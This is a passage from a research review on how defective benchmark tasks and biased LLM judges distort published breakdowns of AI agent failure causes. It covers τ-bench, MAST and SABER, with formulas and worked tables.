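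Instructions like these may not stop reviewers from being influenced by what they have already seen. Scale AI avoids this problem by having a second engineer solve the repaired task without the reference solution, but that takes more work. For a failed run, an easier precaution is to have the reviewer compare the agent's result with the task statement and write down a verdict before opening the tests.

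People who check an auditor's findings may accept them more readily than if they had started from the task itself, because each finding comes with a claim, a reason and file references. The confirmation rates of 73% and 92% may therefore be somewhat inflated. To guard against this in its review of SWE-Bench Pro, OpenAI had engineers judge each task before they saw the automated analysis.

### Excusing the agent and blaming it

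An auditor that looks for defects in tasks may also excuse agents that made mistakes. Hu and colleagues found that the weaker models they tested blamed the task too often, constructing "plausible defenses of the agent" instead of finding the root cause. Such defenses are easy to write because almost every task statement leaves something out, and a fluent model can connect the omission to the failure even when the omission had no effect.

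The prompts may encourage this. In trajectory mode, Wang and colleagues tell the auditor to look for faults in the benchmark and not to assume that an incomplete solution is the agent's error. They also tell it to report nothing if the evidence is insufficient, and they confirmed most of the findings they checked.

Other models err in the opposite direction. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, judges had to point to the mistake in a run or answer that there was none. The set contained 47 failed runs and 10 successful ones as decoys:

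| | "No mistake" on failed runs | Mistake reported in successful runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 judges | 1 of 47 | 8 of 10 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 9 of 47 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 11 of 47 | – |
| OpenAI o3 | 13 of 47 | – |
| Human annotator A | 11 of 30 | 0 of 10 |
| Human annotator B | 7 of 30 | 1 of 10 |

The GPT-6 judges reported mistakes in nearly every run, including most of the successful runs used as decoys. There were only 10 decoys, and a successful run can contain a real mistake that the agent later corrected, but the human annotators reported almost no mistakes in the same runs. The GPT-6 judges were also the most consistent, giving identical answers in three passes on 15 and 19 of 20 runs, compared with 5 or 6 for GPT-5.5 and o3. A researcher who chose judges by consistency alone would have picked the ones most likely to blame the agent.

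Running code can add to this tendency. *Can LLMs Detect Benchmark Defects?*, an ICML workshop abstract, tests models on defects that benchmark developers have acknowledged. When GPT-5.4 had access to the scoring software, it tended to attribute failures to its own code instead of the benchmark. Gemini mostly did not. Hu and colleagues got their best result with a sandbox, so the effect of running code seems to depend on the model and on whether it is judging its own work or another agent's.

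The same abstract reports that GPT-5.4 identified the actual defect in 35% to 60% of the faulty tasks. Its measured detection rate would have been up to 54 points higher if it had received credit for flagging a faulty task for any reason, so an evaluation of an auditor should check the auditor's reasons as well as its verdicts.

Existing tests of failure attribution may not catch weak judges either. In many of them, the judge must identify which step or which agent in a group caused a failure. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) examined several and found that each could be gamed to some extent. Simple predictors that never compared one step of the run with another matched or beat GPT-4.1, so a good score is weak evidence that a judge followed what happened in the run.

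Opposite errors can also cancel out in the total. Suppose that 30 of 200 failed runs are false failures. A judge recognizes 18 of the 30 and wrongly excuses the agent in 17 of the other 170. It reports 35 false failures, or 17.5%, which is close to the true 15%. But nearly half of the runs on its list are real agent failures, and 12 of the false failures are still in the table of agent errors.

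## How task defects change failure-cause percentages

Researchers who break failures down by cause usually want to improve an agent, so most of their categories are kinds of agent error. A reviewer will classify a false failure as one of these errors unless they notice it and have another category for it.

### Where published tallies put defective tasks

Yao and colleagues set some defective tasks aside in 2024 when they reviewed GPT-4o's 40 failures from one run of each τ-bench retail task. They based their percentages on the 36 failures that they blamed on the agent:

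| | Failures | Share of 36 | Share of 40 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong argument or wrong information | 20 | 56% | 50% |
| Wrong decision | 9 | 25% | 23% |
| Request only partly carried out | 7 | 19% | 18% |
| Faulty user instructions | 4 | – | 10% |

Task defects probably affected more than 10% of the failures. Cuadron and colleagues estimated a ceiling of 92% on the retail tasks, which is equivalent to about 9 impossible tasks. Yao and colleagues had already fixed the 4 tasks they noticed, so these 9 are presumably different. Up to 9 of the 36 failures blamed on GPT-4o (25%) may have come from tasks that no agent could reliably pass. GPT-4o probably made its own mistakes on some of these tasks, and it may have passed others because its mistake happened to match the answer key.

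Yao and colleagues also blamed the agent when the simulated user was careless. In one run, the customer wanted a less bright lamp, preferably one with an AC adapter. The agent recommended the wrong lamp, and the simulated user accepted it without checking. Yao and colleagues suggest that agents should be able to handle such users because real customers also vary in skill. Blaming the agent is fair in this case because it chose the lamp, but if a simulated user misstates its own scenario, the benchmark is at fault.

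The automatic fault-assignment tool in Sierra's repository for the original τ-bench has four fault types: a partly completed goal, a wrong tool, a wrong tool argument and an unintended action. All four describe what somebody did during the run. If the answer key exchanges an item for itself, the tool would probably label an agent's correct exchange a wrong tool argument. The example command limits the analysis to ten failed runs, and the instructions give no percentages.

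*Identifying & auto-correcting agent failures* (Nina, 2025), published by the evaluation company Atla, reports that the most common retail failure was giving the user wrong information. Other major types were wrong actions and wrong arguments. None of the main categories covers defective tasks. The post doesn't state the number of runs or the percentages, so readers can't estimate how much correcting for defective tasks would change the breakdown.

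### What "specification" means in MAST

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) presents the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), a set of 14 failure modes derived from 150 runs of systems in which several agents work together. A language model then helped label a larger set, reported as more than 1,600 runs from seven frameworks.

An early version of MAST called its first category "specification issues", which sounds like a category for underspecified tasks. The current name is "system design issues", and the modes in it describe how agents behave:

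| Category | Share | Largest modes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| System design issues | 44.2% | Repeating steps (15.7%), not knowing when to stop (12.4%), disobeying the task specification (11.8%) |
| Inter-agent misalignment | 32.3% | Acting against one's own reasoning (13.2%), drifting from the task (7.4%), failing to ask for clarification (6.8%) |
| Task verification | 23.5% | Incorrect verification (9.1%), missing or incomplete verification (8.2%), stopping too early (6.2%) |

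These figures come from later accounts of MAST. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) presents most of them as results from its own runs, but Meiklejohn (2026), in *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 4*, attributes to MAST the same percentages for repeated steps and for acting against one's own reasoning. He also quotes 12.4% for not knowing when to stop, which brings the first category's total to exactly 44.2%.

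Other papers describe the first category in conflicting ways. *LumiMAS* (2025) uses the old name but defines "disobey task specification" as a failure to follow the task's requirements, which is an agent error. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) lists "specification ambiguity" and missing constraints under the category, while *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) describes it as architectural flaws such as poor task routing. Someone who read only the *Coordination* paper might conclude that vague specifications cause 44% of failures, which MAST doesn't show.

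MAST's failure mode for not asking for clarification covers cases where an agent continues although something is unclear. MAST classifies these as problems between agents. That makes sense if another agent has the missing detail, but if no agent in the system has it, the task may be at fault.

Agent Communications Vault's *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, a summary of the early version, reports close agreement among the human expert labelers, with a kappa of about 0.88. They evidently applied the failure modes consistently, but none of the 14 modes is for defective tasks. The labelers could all agree that an agent disobeyed the specification without checking whether the answer key was right.

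The denominator is also unclear. The percentages add up to 100%, but an agent may both repeat steps and not know when to stop in the same run. If labelers recorded both problems, the 15.7% for repeated steps is a share of all recorded problems, and readers can infer little from it about the share of failed runs that contained repeated steps.

### Categories for missing information and faulty software

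*AgentRx* (2026), a method for finding the step where a run went wrong, has a category called "under-specified user intent" for runs in which the agent couldn't finish because it lacked information. According to *AgentAtlas* (2026), *AgentRx* has nine categories and gives each failure a single label.

Failures caused by wrong answer keys are harder to classify. Under "instruction/plan adherence failure", the checklist asks whether the agent skipped, reordered or added a step compared with what the "ground-truth/policy" requires, but the answer key and the policy can conflict. In τ-bench's delayed-flight task, the original key requires a $150 certificate that the policy forbids, so an agent departs from one or the other whether or not it issues the certificate. Only an agent that refuses to issue it fails the task, so a tally of failed runs would include an agent that followed the policy but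 not one that broke it.

*When Agents Fail* (2026) compares model-harness pairs on six benchmarks to find out whether failures come from the model or from the harness, the software around it. It records whether a run solved the task separately from whether it ended properly, because a run can end properly without solving the task, or end abnormally and still earn credit. If a faulty test rejects a correct result, the run looks the same as one with a wrong answer. Defects matter less when comparing harnesses, because a task that every pair fails doesn't change the gap between their scores.

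*HarnessForge* (2026) uses an agent to diagnose and improve harnesses. Its instructions require the agent to distinguish weaknesses that would also appear elsewhere from "benchmark-specific artifacts". This should stop the agent from redesigning a harness around one benchmark's quirks, but the distinction guides repairs and doesn't produce a count of defective tasks.

### Why the share rises as agents improve

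Even a few defective tasks can account for many of a strong agent's failures. Let d be the share of tasks that are defective, q the agent's failure rate on those tasks, and f its failure rate on sound tasks. Failures on defective tasks then make up dq of all runs, and failures on sound tasks make up (1 − d)f. The share of failures that fall on defective tasks is

dq / (dq + (1 − d)f)

Suppose 10% of a benchmark's tasks are defective and an agent fails all of them. If it also fails half of the sound tasks, 18% of its failures are on defective tasks. If it fails only a tenth of the sound tasks, that share rises to 53%, although the benchmark hasn't changed.

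Some of these failures would have happened anyway. If the defective tasks are otherwise as hard as the rest, the agent would have failed a share f of them through its own mistakes. Only the excess, q − f, is due to the defects, so the share of all failures that are false is

d(q − f) / (dq + (1 − d)f)

Agents also pass some defective tasks by luck or from memory, which makes q less than 1. Suppose the tests on a defective task reject half of the results that do what the statement asks. An agent that would fail 10% of the tasks anyway then fails 55% of them: the original 10%, plus half of the remaining 90%. With 10% of tasks defective, the results are:

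| Failure rate on sound tasks | On defective tasks, if all results are rejected | False failures | On defective tasks, if half of good results are rejected | False failures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 12% | 2% | 11% | 1% |
| 50% | 18% | 9% | 14% | 5% |
| 30% | 27% | 19% | 19% | 10% |
| 10% | 53% | 47% | 38% | 31% |

The share of failures that occur on defective tasks depends on the ratio of the failure rate on defective tasks to the failure rate on sound ones. As agents improve, this share rises only if their failure rate falls proportionally faster on sound tasks than on defective ones. If both rates halve, the share stays the same.

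Princeton's airline leaderboards allow a check with real agents. The 24 excluded tasks, which have known issues, make up 48% of the benchmark, so d is 48%. The failure rate on them follows from the scores on the *Benchmark* page for all 50 tasks and the *Benchmark* page for the clean subset. The calculation assumes that the same agent is at the top of both lists and the same agent is at the bottom:

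| | Failure rate on clean tasks | Failure rate on excluded tasks | Share of failures on excluded tasks | False failures, if excluded tasks are otherwise as hard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lowest-scoring agent | 68% | 90% | 55% | 14% |
| Mean of 13 agents | 38% | 75% | 64% | 32% |
| Highest-scoring agent | 17% | 68% | 79% | 59% |

The strongest agent's failure rate is three-quarters lower than the weakest agent's on clean tasks, but only a quarter lower on excluded tasks. A breakdown of the strongest agent's failures would therefore mostly describe runs on tasks with known issues. The last column is less certain because the excluded tasks may also be harder, which would lower the number of false failures. Undeserved passes on those tasks would raise it.

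Task defects change failure-cause percentages less on benchmarks that agents mostly fail. In *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), the best of 12 models compared with one harness scored 21.1%. Even if a fifth of the tasks rejected every result, those tasks would account for about 25% of that model's failures, and only about 7% of its failures would be false.

### Removing 20 false failures from a tally of 100

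Knowing the number of false failures isn't enough to correct a tally, because the new percentages also depend on how the analyst had labeled those runs. In an invented example, an analyst classifies 100 failed runs, and reviewers later find that 20 are false failures. If most of the 20 had the label "misread the request", that category shrinks. If most had the label "wrong action", its share grows:

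| | Original tally | 15 of the 20 were "misread", 5 "wrong action" | 2 of the 20 were "misread", 18 "wrong action" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Misread the request | 30 (30%) | 15 (19%) | 28 (35%) |
| Wrong action | 40 (40%) | 35 (44%) | 22 (28%) |
| Work left unfinished | 20 (20%) | 20 (25%) | 20 (25%) |
| Undetermined | 10 (10%) | 10 (13%) | 10 (13%) |
| Total | 100 | 80 | 80 |

The share of misread requests stays at 30% only if 6 of the 20 false failures had that label, the same proportion as in the whole tally. The share falls if more than 6 had it and rises if fewer did. The share of unfinished work goes up in both cases, even though nobody reclassified any of the runs with that label.

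Whether removing false failures raises or lowers the share of misinterpretation errors probably depends on the benchmark. In τ-bench, an analyst can compare the agent's tool calls with the answer key, so when the key is wrong, the analyst tends to label the failure "wrong action" or "wrong argument". Removing these failures would raise the share of misinterpretation errors. In a coding benchmark, an agent may choose a reasonable reading of a vague issue and fail tests written for another one. An analyst is more likely to say that the agent misread the issue, so removing these failures would lower the share.

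Data tasks can have the same problem. In one case from *ELT-Bench-Verified*, the agent used figures for 2009/2010, while the stored answer used 2010/2011. The auditors considered the agent's choice defensible, but an analyst who trusted the stored answer would probably record it as a misinterpretation.

To correct a published tally, an analyst therefore has to go back to the runs, or at least find out which labels the false failures received, rather than take the same percentage off every category.

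### How far SABER's regression is circular

Cuadron and colleagues used a different method to explain failures. They divided an agent's actions into those that change the environment, such as cancelling a booking, and those that only look things up. For each run, they counted the actions of each type and compared the totals with those of a successful reference run on the same task. For changes, the distance is

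d_mut = |M(run) − M(reference)|

where M is the number of changes. They then used logistic regression to estimate how the odds of success vary with this distance and with the equivalent distance for lookups. The odds ratios for one additional deviation are:

| | Changes, retail | Changes, airline | Lookups, retail | Lookups, airline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 0.35 | 0.13 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
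| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| Qwen3-Thinking | 0.45 | 0.09 | 0.98 | 0.89 |

An odds ratio of 0.04 means that one extra or missing change reduces the odds of success by 96%, which would lower a 50% chance of success to about 4%. (The paper's abstract gives the largest reductions as 92% for airline and 96% for retail, but its table reverses them.) Cuadron and colleagues conclude that errors in changes cause most failures and that deviations in lookups matter little.

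Much of this contrast follows from τ-bench's scoring rule, which compares final databases. An extra or missing change nearly always leaves a different database, so the run fails. A lookup can't alter the database, though a missing one may cause a later mistake. Even with perfect answer keys, changes would therefore matter much more than lookups in the regression.

The distance counts actions and ignores their details, so the result isn't true purely by definition. An agent that makes the right number of changes but refunds the wrong card has a distance of zero and still fails. The regression therefore provides some information about how often failures involve the wrong number of changes.

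Faulty keys add a second kind of circularity because the regression results come from the original τ-bench, before the corrections. In the delayed-flight task, the original key includes one change, a certificate that the policy forbids. An agent that follows the policy makes no changes and scores zero. If the reference run matches the original key, the agent's run is at a distance of one from it, and the regression counts correct behavior as a harmful deviation. If the reference run matches the corrected key, the distance is zero but the agent still fails, which weakens the apparent link between deviations and failure.

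Cuadron and colleagues call the reference runs successful but don't say where they came from, and neither does the section they refer to on correcting τ-bench. On the original benchmark, a run succeeds only if it reaches the database that the original key produces. The references would therefore usually reproduce the key's errors, whether they were the key's own actions or an agent's successful runs. References built from the corrected keys would avoid this problem, but they would have failed under the original scoring wherever the corrected and original keys produce different databases.

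Judging by the appendix, this could affect at least 11 of the 24 airline tasks with corrected keys, because their corrections alter the number of changes. Seven remove a cancellation or certificate, and four add a change that the original key lacked. A perfect agent would deviate from the original key on all 11 tasks and fail them. On the 26 airline tasks with no corrected key, it would not deviate and should normally pass. A regression on these 37 tasks would attribute the failures to the agent's deviations, even though the agent had made no mistakes. Some of the 11 corrections are disputable, so the real number may be smaller.

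Only 2 of the 18 retail corrections clearly alter the number of changes. In both, the original answer key included returns even though the customer was being transferred to a human. Faulty keys therefore can't explain much of the retail result, but the scoring rule can. For all three models, the link between the number of changes and failure is stronger on the airline tasks than on the retail tasks. Faulty airline keys could have inflated the link, but the airline's more complicated rules could also explain the difference.

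Repeated runs make the problem worse because one wrong answer key can produce six similar failures. The 690 retail runs for GPT-5 average six per task, and the 297 airline runs average about six. Unless the regression accounted for this repetition, its p-values overstate the strength of the evidence.

Checking tasks with a solver that isn't independent of the scoring program can hide errors. *Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (2026) used a reference solver derived from the same function as its scoring program. Both contained the same physics error, so the check passed. The error was discovered only when three agents independently gave the correct answer and all failed.

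Results on the corrected tasks are better evidence that agents should take care with changes. When Qwen3-Thinking had to ask the user to confirm each change, its airline score rose from 58.0% to 68.7%, and its retail score from 66.9% to 80.5%. Reminding it of the rules before a change helped about as much. These gains don't depend on the reference runs, but a simulated user asked to confirm an action may also reveal a preference that the agent should have asked about earlier.

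A less circular regression would use the corrected keys for both the references and the scores, and its distance measure would include the details of each change. People would also need to judge whether each run had served the customer, so that the measure of success didn't come from the same key as the reference.

### What a usable tally has to report

Analysts should screen tasks for defects before they label runs, and report how many failures came from tasks they judged defective. Tasks that no agent passes are a good place to start. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) calls a pass rate of 0% over many trials a red flag for a broken task or scoring program. The developers of the power-systems benchmark treated any failure shared by all their agents as a likely defect. They found unstated conventions and overly strict comparisons by correcting the specification and checking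 whether the agents then passed.

The check afterwards is necessary because a sound task can be too hard for every agent. The screening also misses defects that agents get past by luck, such as the τ-bench scenario with two credit cards. A severity rating would help readers estimate q. Tu and colleagues rate a defect as critical if the task is impossible or fundamentally broken, and as medium if it affects only some valid approaches. An agent should nearly always fail a task with a critical defect, but it may pass one with a medium defect if it happens to choose an accepted approach.

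A tally also has to state its denominator. *ELT-Bench-Verified* attributes 33.0% of mismatched data columns to the benchmark. A task contains many columns, however, so the results look different when the 81 failed tasks are counted instead:

| Cause of the mismatches in a failed task | Tasks | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Benchmark errors only | 12 | 14.8% |
| Both benchmark and agent errors | 55 | 67.9% |
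| Agent errors only | 14 | 17.3% |

The benchmark contributed to 83% of the failures and was the only cause of 15%. Only the 12 tasks in the first row would have passed if the benchmark alone had been corrected. The 33.0% figure is useful for repairing the benchmark, but it isn't a share of failed tasks.

The denominator can also shrink because analysts leave out some failures. In *Agents' Last Exam*, 47% of "classifiable" failures are errors of approach, either wrong strategies (30%) or giving up too soon (17%). The paper excludes runs that ended because of a timeout or exhausted resources and analyzes them separately. If such runs were 30% of all failures, for example, errors of approach would account for only 33% of all failures. Analysts should list the failures they exclude. They should also report the agent's overall score, because the same defects make up a larger share of a strong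 agent's failures.

Agreement between labelers needs two figures, one for whether the agent or the task was at fault and one for the type of agent error. Labelers can agree on one and disagree on the other, as the two models did in Dong and colleagues' review of browser and desktop runs. A kappa for error types does not show whether labelers would have recognized a defective task.

Finally, labelers need to be able to record a failure without naming a cause. The labeling instructions in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) include the answer "no identifiable error", with the direction "don't invent a cause to fill the field". This answer differs from "undetermined", which means there isn't enough evidence to decide. If a labeler finds no error in a failed run, someone should check the answer key, whereas an undetermined run may need a screenshot or a rerun.

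Undetermined cases also limit how precise the percentages can be. In the first correction of the invented tally, 15 of the 80 remaining failures were classed as misread requests and 10 as undetermined. The true share of misread requests could be anywhere from 19%, if none of the 10 were misread requests, to 31%, if all of them were.
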